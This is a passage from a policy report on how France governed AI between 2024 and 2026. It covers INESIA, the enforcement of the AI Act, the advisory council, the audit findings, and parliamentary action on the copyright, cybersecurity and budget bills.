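The network's members have also tested systems together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *International Joint Testing Exercise* describes an exercise in which several institutes checked AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. They worked in several languages because safeguards that hold in English may fail in another language. France took part, and its language skills made it a useful partner even without a large testing team.

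Through the network, INESIA can copy other institutes' methods and learn from their mistakes. The network cannot give it access to models, because companies make agreements with each institute separately.

On 17 July 2026 the French and German governments agreed in Bonn to strengthen cooperation between the bodies that evaluate their most advanced models. The agreement involves INESIA, the SGDSN and the DGE in France, and the AI Safety and Security Institute in Germany. The two governments want Europe to be able to evaluate models without depending on private laboratories or foreign authorities, and they promised to support the expertise of the EU's AI Office. Alliancy noted that the declaration gave no details of projects or funding.

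### Whether INESIA should have a statute

Before INESIA existed, several French bodies had asked for a stronger institution. In January 2024 the CSNP (2024), a commission on digital affairs made up mostly of deputies and senators, recommended an independent national authority for AI. The think tank Institut Montaigne wanted an authority whose main task would be to evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced AI. In *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA*, it pointed out that Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced institutes in late 2023 and that France was falling behind. As a first step, it proposed opening a centre in 2024 that would bring together existing experts.

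INESIA looks much like that first step, taken a year late, but the government has not taken the second. Although the AI Commission had advised against a single authority for enforcing the AI Act, a body could still evaluate frontier models and leave enforcement in each sector to the existing regulators.

The network had advantages at the start, because the government could launch it before the Paris summit without asking a divided Assembly for a bill, and could draw on people who already knew how to test AI systems. France has few such people, and a new institute would have had to hire many of them away from Inria, LNE or ANSSI.

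The gain in speed was smaller than it looked. INESIA took another year to publish a roadmap, which has no dates for the most important work. Its members have their own managers and budgets, so they can put their own tasks first. The national AI coordinator had run into the same problem with the ministries.

The institute's independence is a more serious concern. The DGE helps steer the institute, which may have to publish a bad result about a French company the DGE is trying to help. There is no sign that the DGE has suppressed such a result, and the SGDSN also helps steer the institute and represents security interests. But outsiders would find it easier to trust the institute's findings if neither department could stop their publication.

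The need for legal powers over developers is a fairly weak reason for a French statute, because the AI Act already lets the EU's AI Office ask developers of general-purpose models for information, evaluate the models and appoint outside experts to help. A French law imposing its own duties on the same models could conflict with the Act. Neither France nor the EU can easily force an American company to hand over a model that it has not put on the European market. INESIA's members could probably get further with developers by working as experts for the AI Office, which has legal powers under the Act and covers a market of 27 countries.

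The government could also strengthen INESIA by decree, giving it its own director, budget and staff, if it fitted an existing category of public establishment. This would fix much of what is wrong with the present arrangement, but INESIA would duplicate some of its members' work. Ministers could still replace the director or rewrite the decree. It would take a statute to prevent that, or to impose a duty to publish results that no minister could waive.

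## Ministers, ministries and the advisory council, 2024 to 2026

The SGDSN deals with AI as a security matter. The Ministry of the Economy, known as "Bercy" after its Paris neighbourhood, handles most other AI business. A junior minister there speaks for AI policy, and the DGE does much of the work on it.

### A junior minister at Bercy

AI first appeared in a French minister's title in September 2024, according to the Cour des comptes. Clara Chappaz joined Michel Barnier's government as secretary of state for AI and digital affairs, the lowest ministerial rank, under the minister for higher education and research. In December François Bayrou's new government made her a minister delegate, one rank higher, and moved her to the Ministry of the Economy. Anne Le Hénanff, a member of the National Assembly until then, took over in October 2025 under Sébastien Lecornu and still held the post on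 2 December 2026.

A minister delegate has a few political advisers but no department of her own. DGE officials work for Le Hénanff on AI but answer to the Minister of the Economy, who in December 2026 was Roland Lescure. Under the usual terms of such a post, she can sign orders and decisions in her field on the senior minister's behalf, and both ministers countersign decrees. Neither can make general rules unless a statute or decree allows it.

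She also does not sign funding decisions for AI projects under France 2030, the main source of money. The Prime Minister's investment secretariat (SGPI) signs them after a committee of ministries has approved the project. Anything above 15 million euros also needs approval from the heads of the government departments concerned and then from the Prime Minister, which takes several months.

Le Hénanff's influence therefore depends a good deal on working with colleagues. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff* (2026), she told deputies about her first three months in office. She was working with the Prime Minister to finish a circular on the state's digital purchases, and with David Amiel, the minister responsible for reforming the administration, to bring Mistral's products into the ministries. The High Commission for Strategy and Planning, also outside her ministry,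 was setting up an observatory to measure France's dependence on foreign digital suppliers.

The same pattern appeared on 2 December 2026, when four ministers spoke at an AI conference at Bercy, as Alliancy's *Le gouvernement relance son plan IA pour les PME* reported. Lescure and Le Hénanff announced guarantees for bank loans to small companies that invest in AI. Philippe Baptiste, the minister for higher education and research, spoke about degrees, and the labour minister, Jean-Pierre Farandou, proposed that employers and unions negotiate a national agreement on AI at work.

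### What turnover did to continuity

Four governments took office in the thirteen months from September 2024, and Chappaz served in two of them. Naïma Moutchou then held the AI portfolio in the first Lecornu government, which resigned in October 2025, the morning after the President appointed it.

The DGE's post of national AI coordinator was also vacant from July 2025 to March 2026. In a written question to the Ministère de l'Économie, which the Assembly published on 14 July 2026, the deputy Antoine Valentin said nobody had steered the strategy for those eight months. He attributed this finding to the Cour des comptes, but its report came out four months before the vacancy ended. He probably overstated the problem, since the DGE, the SGPI and the research institute Inria were all still at work. But the coordinator chairs both monthly committees that run the strategy, so the vacancy mattered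 more than the small size of his team would suggest.

Officials continued some work between ministers. The government appointed the members of its AI advisory council on 8 September 2025, the day the Assembly voted Bayrou out, and the next day the DGE published its plan for enforcing the AI Act. Le Hénanff kept Osez l'IA ("Dare to use AI"), a plan for businesses launched in July 2025 under Chappaz. The changes of minister seem to have delayed decisions more than they altered the policy, which the President and the DGE had shaped before Le Hénanff arrived.

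### The DGE and the enforcement of the AI Act

The DGE takes part in nearly every civilian AI decision, from the national strategy to the steering of INESIA. It promotes the industry and has also had a large say in who will supervise it, because it designed the French system for enforcing the AI Act.

The Act divides this supervision between the Commission's AI Office, which deals with general-purpose models, and national authorities, which deal with most of the systems that companies and public bodies use. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and France missed that deadline. On 9 September the DGE published a plan with the DGCCRF, Bercy's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Draft law establishing scheme for designation of national authorities*.

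*EU AI Act Implementation*, an overview of the plan, counts seventeen authorities. Three would supervise most uses of AI. The CNIL, the independent data protection authority, would supervise 15 types of use, the DGCCRF 14, and Arcom, the regulator for broadcasting and online platforms, 7. The rest would mostly supervise AI in the fields they already work in. The banking supervisor, for example, would check systems that assess whether someone can repay a loan.

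The CNIL had the most uses on this list, but the plan left coordination to the economy ministry (Bercy). LeMagIT's *IA et définition des données personnelles* reported that the ministry wanted to keep control and that the CNIL would not lead, or at least not alone. In February 2026 the government changed its position and tabled an amendment in the Senate to give the CNIL a leading role again.

The change made sense because many high-risk systems process personal data, so the CNIL will often have to examine them anyway. It has had a team working on AI since 2023, has published 13 practical guides, and has advised eight projects testing AI in public services. It also takes no instructions from ministers, whereas the DGCCRF belongs to a ministry that may be promoting the company under investigation. For systems used in policing, border control and the courts, the Act requires an authority with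 that kind of independence.

Because it is independent, the CNIL can also disagree with the government in public. Like Le Hénanff, it supports simplifying EU digital law, but it has criticised a proposal in the digital Omnibus to change the definition of personal data. Its president, Marie-Laure Denis, also has reservations about giving the AI Office sole authority in some areas, because this could sideline national authorities and limit their investigations.

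### The missing statute

France needs a statute to give these authorities their powers under the Act. Parliament had not passed one by early December 2026.

The government put the rules in a "Ddadue", a catch-all bill that adapts French law to recent EU legislation. The Council of Ministers discussed it on 10 November 2025, according to ChannelNews' *L’Arcep en passe de réguler le Data Act en France*, more than three months after the EU's deadline. The Senate's economic affairs committee adopted its version on 4 February 2026. The Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026) noted that this was the fifth such bill in five years. Only Article 24 concerned the AI Act, and the bill also covered energy, farming and fishing.

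The government tabled another bill before that one had become law. Its 52 articles again cover the AI Act, along with foreign investment and environmental crime. actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* doubted the new bill's prospects. Catch-all bills save the government from having to find time for many small ones, but a dispute over energy or farming can then delay the rules on AI.

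The delay has done less damage than it might have, because the EU has postponed most of the high-risk duties until December 2027 or later. Meanwhile, the CNIL can act against AI systems under data protection law, and the DGCCRF under consumer law. But the Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and without the statute the French authorities cannot fine companies under the Act for breaking them.

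### AI inside the administration

Amiel, who by September 2026 was minister for public action and public accounts, leads on the state's own use of AI and presented a plan for it in June 2026. The government is due to replace Dinum, the Prime Minister's digital directorate, with a new body called ARIANE on 1 January 2027. FW.MEDIA's *De la DINUM à ARIANE* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that digital technology was becoming a "régalien" function, the French term for core state powers such as defence and justice. Le Hénanff had used the same word when she spoke to deputies in January.

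The executive can replace Dinum by decree, provided that ARIANE remains an ordinary government service.

Dinum's record on AI was mixed. The Cour des comptes criticised it for preferring to develop its own tools when French software companies might have had better ones. In 2023 Dinum tested an AI assistant for staff at France Services, the local counters where people get help with paperwork. Its answers were not good enough, and staff could not reliably trace its sources. Other prototypes worked well in trials, but few spread nationwide or to other ministries.

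The advantage of Dinum's approach is that the state can inspect and adapt software it wrote itself. The Cour accepted that free software has its uses but did not want the preference for it to come before finding products that would last. It also wanted state purchases to help French suppliers grow. But buying software creates a different dependence, and choosing a French supplier does not guarantee independence. Valentin pointed out that Mistral's main investors are not European.

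The government has since moved towards buying software. On 10 September 2026, Amiel and Le Hénanff signed a pact with organisations representing French software and cybersecurity companies. According to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*, the state promised closer dialogue with the industry to bring "sovereign" products into the administration faster.

The government has also promised all public employees a single sovereign AI assistant by the end of 2026. In July, it had not said which data centres would host the assistant, and Valentin asked the Ministère de l'Économie whether they would have SecNumCloud, ANSSI's certificate for secure cloud services. This matters because an assistant built by a French company can still run on servers whose owner has to obey another country's law.

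In June 2026 Lecornu announced a further 655 million euros for AI from France 2030. That is more than twice what the state had paid out under the second phase of the AI strategy by mid-2025. The announcement probably increased AI's share of France 2030 without increasing the programme's total budget.

The government can take months to specify how it will use money announced in this way. In April 2026, after an attack on the agency that issues identity documents, Lecornu promised 200 million euros from France 2030 for the state's cybersecurity. The Ministry of the Economy did not explain how it would divide the sum until 4 December, according to Journal du Net's *Le gouvernement français prévoit 200 millions d'euros pour renforcer la cybersécurité*. It set aside 130 million for AI-based tools that detect attacks and search for weaknesses in government systems. The other 70 million will support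 French suppliers and research, including research on encryption that future quantum computers could not break.

### The advisory council

The government gets outside advice from CIANum, the AI and digital council co-chaired by Anne Bouverot, the President's envoy for the Paris summit. CIANum replaced the Conseil national du numérique, which had dealt with digital policy in general. A decree of 8 December 2017, amended on 4 September 2025, sets CIANum's rules.

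The council has two co-chairs and fifteen members, all unpaid. Eight members are experts from business, research, public service or civil society. Three represent other advisory bodies, including the national committee on digital ethics. The other four are two deputies and two senators, chosen by the presidents of the two houses. Those the Prime Minister appoints serve two-year terms, renewable once.

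Parliament has four seats on the advisory council, whereas it had none on the AI Commission of 2023. But the parliamentary members cannot commit their houses, and they are too few to put a subject on the agenda by themselves, because only the Prime Minister, the minister for AI (alone or with other ministers) or a majority of the council's members can ask the council for an opinion. The government may consult the council on digital bills and decrees but does not have to.

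*The AI and Digital Council*, by the French AI and Digital Council, describes the council as independent but "under the authority" of the minister delegate. Members are free to write what they think, but the council must relate its yearly programme to the minister's priorities. Its permanent staff work from the DGE, so the council would rely on the DGE for offices even if it wanted to criticise the DGE.

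### How one report reached the President

CIANum's report on generative AI and vulnerable people extended work that began more than a year earlier, when the President started asking what digital technology was doing to democracy. The generative AI it covers includes chatbots, AI companions and toys with AI in them. About 33 million people in France were using generative AI at the start of 2026.

The council formed a working group of nine independent experts led by Serena Villata, an AI researcher, and the psychiatrists Raphaël Gaillard and Amine Benyamina. The group held 55 hearings with doctors, researchers, companies, child protection associations and others. Its report, *Protéger sans empêcher* ("Protecting without preventing"), covers risks to individuals and groups and makes 18 recommendations. The Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités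 »* (2026) announced the report on 10 November, the day after the Paris Call.

The President cannot formally ask CIANum for an opinion, although he receives its annual report. Yet the Élysée presented the work as a continuation of his own thinking and published the news itself. The council officially comes under a junior minister, but its advice reached the President because the subject already interested him. Advice on a subject he does not follow would have to go through Le Hénanff and the ministries.

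None of the 18 recommendations is legally binding, and the council's published rules do not require the government to answer them. A public information campaign would need only a minister's decision and some money. New duties on companies that sell AI companions would need a statute, and the government would have to show that the duties were compatible with EU law. Three weeks after the report came out, the four ministers at Bercy concentrated on getting small companies to use AI and on AI's effects on young people's jobs.

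The response to earlier advice on children and screens suggests how quickly the government is likely to act on CIANum's recommendations. A commission that Benyamina co-chaired reported to the President in April 2024 and recommended keeping younger teenagers off social media. In January 2026 Le Hénanff told deputies that the government was still preparing a bill to bar under-15s from social media. A presidential election is due in the spring of 2027, so any CIANum recommendations that need a statute will probably be left to the next government.

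### The Cour des comptes on the second phase

In November 2025 the Cour des comptes published an assessment of how these offices had managed the AI strategy. Its auditors examined about twenty bodies and interviewed some fifty people. The strategy's second phase, which mostly ran from 2023 to 2025, had begun without an overall evaluation of the first. Officials had to change its priorities after ChatGPT appeared, because they had not foreseen how much generative AI would matter.

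The table shows how the state finally planned to spend the France 2030 money for this phase.

| Priority | Programmed, in millions of euros | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 687.9 | 65% |
| Embedded, energy-saving and trusted AI, including INESIA | 221.0 | 21% |
| Generative AI | 136.2 | 13% |
| Adoption of AI by companies | 10.0 | 1% |
| Total | 1,055.2 | 100% |

The main aim of the phase was to spread AI through the economy, but the priority closest to that aim received 1 per cent of the money.

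By 30 June 2025 the state had committed 830 million euros and paid out 289 million. Payments were 27 per cent of the programmed budget. The Cour's summary gives spending as 35 per cent because it compares payments with commitments.

The largest item, worth 360 million euros, was a group of nine university centres called "IA Clusters". Ministers had announced them in November 2021, but the state committed the first money only in late 2024, two years after the universities had submitted their bids. It had paid 61 million by mid-2025. Payments on five-year grants are normally spread out and somewhat delayed, so the low figure does not mean the centres had failed. The three years between the announcement and the first commitment are harder to defend in a field that changes quickly.

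The total is much larger when it includes AI projects in other strategies. On that basis, the SGPI estimated that France 2030 as a whole had committed 3.4 billion euros to AI by the end of 2024. France 2030 also invests in areas that AI depends on, such as cloud computing and electricity. Ministers can therefore quote very different sums, each with a real basis, which makes it hard for deputies to judge whether funding is growing.

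### Missed priorities

The Cour found several successes. France had risen from thirteenth to fifth place in the Global AI Index between September 2024 and September 2025. More than 1,000 French AI start-ups were active, twice as many as in 2021, and about ten French organisations were working on generative AI, up from one at the start of 2023. State funding cannot account for all of this growth, since private investors put nearly 2 billion euros into the start-ups in 2024 alone.

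The strategy did much less for people who were not AI specialists. Schools, universities and professional training had not caught up with the technology. The Cour called progress inside the administration very disappointing and found no formal link between the national strategy and the regions' own AI plans. It also criticised the country's leaders for talking more about French excellence than about the disruption AI would cause.

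The disruption may already have reached the job market. At the December 2026 conference, Baptiste said that permanent jobs for people under 30 had fallen by 30 per cent in four years in the sectors that generative AI affects directly. According to Alliancy, a Banque de France study found that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by about 28 per cent since late 2022 in the most exposed occupations, against 8 per cent in the least exposed. Higher interest rates, remote working and a downturn in the technology industry affected the same jobs over the same period, according to the study.

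The government launched Osez l'IA in July 2025 to speed up companies' adoption of AI. At the time, 13 per cent of small and medium-sized companies used AI, and the government wanted to reach 80 per cent by 2030. The plan included 5,000 diagnostics, in which an adviser helps a company work out how it could use AI and the state pays 40 per cent of the cost. A year later, companies had started only 70. At the December conference ministers announced 2,000 more over two years, although companies had not taken up most of the original 5,000. The loan guarantees may work better. The state will provide 27.5 million euros to cover more than 130 million euros of bank loans, so the public cost will depend on how many borrowers fail to repay.

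### "Complex" governance and the government's answer

The Cour said the strategy's governance was still "complex", despite some good examples of cooperation between programmes. It argued that the state could no longer run AI policy as one of some twenty France 2030 strategies, because AI now affected most areas of government. It asked the government to replace the coordinator with a general secretariat for AI by the end of 2025. The secretariat would report directly to the Prime Minister, control the AI budget and have authority over the other bodies involved. It would have a proper team, drawn from ministries' existing staff, and CIANum would move under it.

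Such a secretariat would have the authority over ministries that the coordinator lacks. But the coordinator was weak even when the post was in the Prime Minister's services, so a higher position would not be enough without the staff and budget. The proposal would also strengthen Matignon at the expense of the ministries. It would not by itself train teachers or persuade small companies to use AI, the two areas where the Cour found the worst results.

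In January 2026, the chair of the Assembly's economic affairs committee asked Le Hénanff whether the strategy was credible when France had put in only 2.5 billion euros of public funds since 2018. She replied that the state had begun the effort but could not pay for everything, and that the private sector had to contribute. She cited the 109 billion euros of investment announced at the Paris summit and promised to speed up Osez l'IA.

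That reasonably answers the criticism that France spends too little, but the Cour mainly complained that the state had been slow to use the money it had and had neglected some of its own priorities. By June 2025 the state had committed only about 2.1 billion of the 2.5 billion, going by the Cour's figures for the two phases, and had paid out considerably less.

The government filled the coordinator's post in March 2026, three months after the date by which the Cour had wanted a secretariat to replace it.

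## What Parliament has done about AI, 2023 to 2026

Parliament's science office, OPECST, asked for stronger steering of AI policy a year before the Cour des comptes did. In November 2024 it published *ChatGPT, et après ?*, a report with eighteen recommendations. OPECST wanted the government to steer AI policy at the highest level, set clear objectives for it and create a way to evaluate them. Five recommendations were for the Paris summit, including that France propose a single international organisation for the global governance of AI and involve Parliament in organising the summit.

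The government took up little of this. The summit founded no such organisation, deputies got a hearing beforehand but no part in the planning, and the national coordinator stayed in the DGE. The summit did look beyond the risks of AI, as OPECST wanted, but the organisers had chosen a broad agenda before the report came out. Ministers don't have to act on an OPECST report, so the office has the most influence when someone in the executive already agrees with it.

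### Inquiries and questions

A committee of inquiry has more power because witnesses must appear and testify under oath. In 2026 the National Assembly used one to examine France's "digital dependencies", meaning its reliance on foreign cloud services, software and AI. Philippe Latombe chaired the committee and Cyrielle Chatelain was its rapporteur. It held nearly fifty hearings, including one with Cédric O on the AI Act, and sent questionnaires to every ministry and to some "operators of vital importance", the organisations whose failure would endanger the country.

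At the last hearing, on 20 May, Latombe said the state had made progress in storing its data with sovereign suppliers, but vital operators still relied heavily on American cloud companies, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026). He described private companies in general as massively dependent. He cited an estimate by Cigref, an association of large users of digital technology, that about 264 billion euros a year flow from Europe to the United States. He thought the real loss was much larger, because personal and industrial data also leave Europe and will be used by foreign AI systems.

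The two ministers who testified that day largely agreed. David Amiel said that American suppliers received 80 per cent of what European companies and administrations spent on cloud services and software. A study he had commissioned found that twelve of the state's fifteen most critical dependencies were digital. Anne Le Hénanff pointed to measures already under way, including the observatory of digital dependence and a circular of 5 February on when the state should build or buy software. She was also working with Germany on criteria for favouring European suppliers in fields such as AI and cloud computing.

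The inquiry took on-the-record testimony from ministers and a Mistral co-founder, but on sovereignty it pressed the government to move in a direction it had already taken. It dealt mainly with who supplies France's technology, and much less with whether the most capable AI models are safe.

Written questions are a weaker tool. Ministers are supposed to answer within two months but face no penalty if they are late, and their answers do not bind the government. When Philippe Pradal asked in 2023 about funding for the AI institute on the Côte d'Azur, ministers had already announced the programme of university centres that the institute later joined. The government had already filled the vacant coordinator's post by the time the Assembly published Antoine Valentin's question about it. Such questions make problems public, but neither of these seems to have changed a decision.

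### Members' bills and the copyright dispute

Parliament has passed some rules on AI since 2023, mainly in government bills. The act on the 2024 Olympic Games, passed in 2023, allowed a trial of software that searches camera footage for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags. A 2024 act on digital regulation made it a specific offence to share sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) without the consent of the person shown. Parliament depends on ministers to put its acts into effect. Le Hénanff told the inquiry that the government had completed 84 per cent of the implementing measures for the 2024 act, two years after Parliament passed it.

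The most important AI bill to come from members of Parliament rather than the government is about copyright. Three senators, Laure Darcos, Agnès Evren and Pierre Ouzoulias, led a Senate study of AI and the creative industries. Their report of July 2025 called for more transparency and better pay for creators. The ministries of culture and the economy had begun talks between the creative industries and AI companies in June, but these ended in November without an overall agreement. Darcos told Public Sénat's *Intelligence artificielle* that the talks were not a complete failure, since the two sides had at least met. The senators then decided to introduce a bill.

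At present, an author who sues an AI company has to prove that it used the author's work, usually without being able to see the training data. Under the bill, if a piece of evidence made it plausible that a company had used a work, a court hearing a civil case would presume that it had, unless the company proved otherwise. A chatbot that reproduced passages from a book might provide such evidence. *IA et droit d'auteur* (Bouhadjera, 2026) explained that the court would still have to decide whether the use was lawful, and that the bill would not create an automatic right to payment.

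Rachida Dati, then culture minister, feared that the bill might breach the constitution or EU law. The Senate's president referred it to the Conseil d'État. On 19 March 2026, the Conseil found no conflict with either, provided the senators made some adjustments, according to LeMagIT's *Droit d’auteur*. The senators accepted them, and the Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April.

The government neither backed the bill nor opposed it outright. Next's *Entrainement des IA et droit d’auteur* reported that ministers shared the senators' aim but warned of too much litigation. Univers Freebox's *IA* reported that Le Hénanff was especially worried about a large number of lawsuits.

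Mistral firmly opposed it. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that a company would have to reveal its trade secrets to prove that a work was absent from a collection of billions of words. Proving that something was not used is hard, but only the developer has a record of what it used. Mensch proposed a levy on the revenue of every AI company operating in Europe. The levy, which would also need legislation, would go into a fund for European culture.

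The bill then stalled in the National Assembly. The cultural affairs committee approved the Senate's text unchanged, but deputies did not reach it on 11 June, the first date set for debate. The Socialist group put it on the agenda for 19 November, the day reserved for its own proposals. It was seventh on the list, according to HeadTopics' *La proposition de loi Laure Darcos retardée par le lobbying IA* (2026).

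Reserved days end at midnight, so opponents can block a bill by prolonging debate. Deputies from Ensemble pour la République, the President's party group, tabled about 110 amendments to a single-article bill, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée à l'Assemblée*. They later withdrew those seen as obstructive. On 18 November the committee adopted a compromise amendment (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). Because this amendment rewrote much of the bill, adopting it in the full Assembly would have made most of the others fall. The far-right Rassemblement national (RN) responded by proposing changes to the compromise itself, which *PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026) described as another attempt to slow the bill down.

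The Assembly did not reach the AI bill on 19 November. It spent the day on long-term unemployment, rent control, living costs in the overseas territories and trade with Israeli settlements, and had not finished the last of these by midnight.

The head of Sacem, the society that collects royalties for musicians, said the purpose of the 110 amendments was obviously to prevent a vote. Sacem also accused Gabriel Attal, who leads the President's group, of protecting Mistral. The number of amendments supports the charge of obstruction but doesn't establish a motive, since Attal's group may have opposed the bill because it agreed with Mistral about the effect on the industry. The government could have offered the bill some of its own priority time, but the bill was still waiting for a debate after 19 November.

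On the same day, the Senate gave final approval to another member's bill on digital companies. The bill, by the deputy Erwan Balanant, strengthens the right of newspapers and news agencies to be paid when platforms such as Google use their content. *Google face à la presse* (Bouhadjera, 2026) reports that the regulator Arcom can now order platforms to hand over data and can set the payment if the two sides disagree. Arcom can also fine platforms up to 1 per cent of their worldwide turnover. All 59 deputies who voted in the Assembly on 12 November supported the bill.

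Members can therefore impose duties and heavy fines on large technology companies without a government bill. But Balanant's bill enforced a right that a 2019 EU directive had established. It also used an existing regulator, which made it easier to comply with Article 40's limits on members' financial proposals. Balanant also belongs to MoDem, a party allied with the President. Arcom still needs resources for its new work, and the head of a publishers' association said these would depend on the 2027 budget, according to Journal du Net's *Le Parlement adopte définitivement une loi sur les droits voisins*.

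### The Resilience bill

ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, needs a statute to enforce the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, because the executive cannot impose heavy fines by itself. France should have put the directive into national law by 17 October 2024. The government's Resilience bill puts NIS2 and two other EU directives, on critical infrastructure and finance, into national law.

Under earlier rules, about 500 critical operators had cybersecurity duties. The bill would extend them to around 15,000 organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and transport. In November 2026 Le Hénanff put the number at more than 18,000. The difference is hard to settle because, as Clubic's *Projet de loi NIS 2* noted, the government had not yet drawn up the final list.

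The organisations would have to manage cyber risks and check the security of their suppliers, and senior managers would have to approve and supervise the measures. Organisations would also have to report serious incidents within 24 hours, then send fuller details within 72 hours and a final report within a month. ANSSI could order an organisation to fix a problem, and could make an attack public if the victim would not.

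The maximum fine for "essential" organisations, broadly the large ones in highly critical sectors, is 10 million euros or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For "important" organisations, which are mostly medium-sized, it is 7 million euros or 1.4 per cent. The state and local authorities are exempt from the fines, although public bodies have suffered some of the worst data thefts.

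It is less clear whether the bill covers AI developers. Deputies added software publishers in committee, and Clubic inferred that companies developing AI tools could be covered. A developer might also fall under NIS2 because it runs data centres or sells cloud services. Either way, the duties concern the security of the company's systems. They could help stop someone from stealing a model, but they would not require the developer to test whether the model could help a user carry out an attack.

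The table shows where the time went.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken | Who mainly controlled the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, after the EU adopted the directive | December 2022 to October 2024 | 22 months | The government |
| First reading in the Senate | October 2024 to March 2025 | 5 months | The Senate and the government |
| Special committee of the Assembly | March to September 2025 | 6 months | The Assembly |
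| Wait for a debate in the full Assembly | September 2025 to November 2026 | 14 months | The government, through its priority over the agenda |
| Debate and vote in the full Assembly | 9 to 17 November 2026 | 8 days | The Assembly |

The government tabled the bill two days before the EU's deadline, so France would have missed the deadline even if both houses had worked unusually fast. The dissolution of the Assembly in June 2024 probably caused some delay, but the government had already had the directive for a year and a half. The government chose the accelerated procedure, which limits the bill to one reading in each house before a joint committee looks for an agreement, and then left the bill pending for more than a year.

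Encrypted messaging was the main obstacle. In early 2025 senators added a clause to a bill on drug trafficking that would have forced services such as WhatsApp and Signal to give the authorities access to messages. Other senators responded by adding Article 16 bis to the Resilience bill, to forbid such "backdoors". The government objected that the article's wording was too broad and could compromise intelligence techniques already in use, according to La Gazette France's *Les députés votent sur le projet de loi cybersécurité*. The Senate was therefore partly responsible for the trouble, because it put a dispute about surveillance into a bill on cybersecurity. But the government could have asked deputies to vote on the article much earlier. It may have hesitated because it had no majority and could have lost.

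On 8 July 2026 the European Commission took France to the EU's Court of Justice. It asked for a lump sum and daily penalties until France finished putting NIS2 into law, ChannelNews' *La transposition de NIS 2 de retour en débat à l’Assemblée nationale* (2026) reported. The NIS2 bill became more urgent in August, when a large theft of data from the tax authorities became public. Deputies were due to debate the bill on 7 October. The day before, the Assembly's conference of presidents, where party group leaders and a government representative settle the agenda, took it off again. Boursorama's *Cybersécurité* attributed this to the parliamentary calendar.

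The Resilience bill finally got its debate because the budget failed. On 4 November the Prime Minister's services announced that the government would use the freed time for the bill if deputies rejected the budget, according to LCP's *Comment le rejet du budget 2027 pourrait débloquer l'examen d'une loi*. Deputies removed Article 16 bis on 10 November by 69 votes to 37, after the government promised not to impose backdoors before the end of the parliamentary session. A week later they passed the bill by 464 to 64, with only the left-wing La France insoumise voting against.

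The margin was too large for opposition to the bill as a whole to explain the delay. Deputies from many groups complained that the bill had reached them so late. Éric Bothorel, one of its rapporteurs and a member of the President's party, said that earlier adoption would undoubtedly have made attacks less effective and might have meant fewer of them, according to Boursorama's *Les députés adoptent le projet de loi cybersécurité*. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, told deputies that some of the measures would have been effective against most of the recent data thefts.

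The bill was not yet law on 19 November. Seven deputies and seven senators still had to agree on a common text, which both houses then had to approve. After that, ANSSI plans to begin with advice and bring in penalties gradually. It expects every organisation to comply fully only by the end of 2028, according to Alliancy's *NIS 2*.

### The 2027 budget

The government presented its 2027 budget bill on 1 October 2026. Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, found that the bill had no article on AI and did not clearly show the 655 million euros that Lecornu had promised in June. The money may still have been included, since AI spending rarely has its own line in the budget, but deputies could not easily tell from the bill whether the government would keep its promise.

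The Assembly votes on a budget's revenue before it considers expenditure. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Vote du budget 2027 à l'Assemblée* (2026), deputies unanimously rejected the revenue part on 4 November, and that vote rejected the whole bill at that reading. The Assembly therefore held its most powerful vote on AI money without a debate by the full house on the spending.

The Senate passed its own version of the revenue part on 29 November, by 194 votes to 119, and planned to debate spending from 30 November to 9 December. By 2 December, Lecornu had several ways to finish the budget, which would affect AI differently.

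| Route | What takes effect | Likely effect on AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Article 49.3 | A text with the changes the government accepts | The government can still add or cut money |
| Ordinance, possible from 17 December | The government's original text | The October plans stand until a later text changes them |
| Special law | Taxes continue, and the state pays for essential services within the previous year's limits | Most new projects wait for a full budget |

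Lecornu called ordinances a last resort. He thought parts of the original budget were already out of date, so he would need a second text to correct it. He had asked the Conseil d'État for its opinion on such a text. Boursorama's *Lecornu prêt à engager sa responsabilité pour faire passer le budget* (2026) reported that he was also preparing for a special law but seemed to favour Article 49.3.

Whichever route he chose, the weak economy put pressure on AI projects. France had gone into recession, and Lecornu wanted savings from some ministries on top of the 43 billion euros already planned. On 19 November he said the state would put protection against cyberattacks ahead of new digital services. According to Alliancy's *Menace cyber “grave et inédite”, Lecornu fait passer la protection de l’État*, he called this a political choice and accepted that some new applications would be late.

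For INESIA, which relies on its members' budgets and staff, this probably matters more than the votes in Parliament. ANSSI should do fairly well if cybersecurity takes priority. Inria and LNE have less protection if their ministries have to cut spending. A special law would also make it harder to start anything new. Evaluation is such a small part of the budget that deputies are unlikely to bring down a government over it, but it could easily lose funding in general cuts.

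### What the loss of a majority changed

The President's parties lost their absolute majority in 2022, but they were still the largest bloc in the Assembly and could often find the extra votes they needed. After the 2024 election they were no longer the largest bloc, and the government now needs opponents to vote with it or abstain. In late November 2026, for example, it passed an end-of-year adjustment to the 2026 budget by 135 votes to 64, without using Article 49.3, because the Socialists and the RN abstained (Journal du Net, *Le Parlement adopte définitivement le projet de loi de fin de gestion*, 2026).

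This has given deputies more power over bills that the government has to pass. In the Resilience bill, they added a preference for ANSSI-approved cybersecurity providers based in France, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). They also created a single desk for reporting incidents to ANSSI, the data protection authority and the financial regulators. The bill would require the Prime Minister to draw up a national cybersecurity strategy and update it every three years. By contrast, the executive has been free to decide when to write an AI strategy and what to put in it.

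On reserved days, any large party, including the President's, can stop another party's bill from coming to a vote. Because the President's group had no majority to defeat the copyright bill, it had more reason to prevent the vote, and the RN helped for its own reasons.

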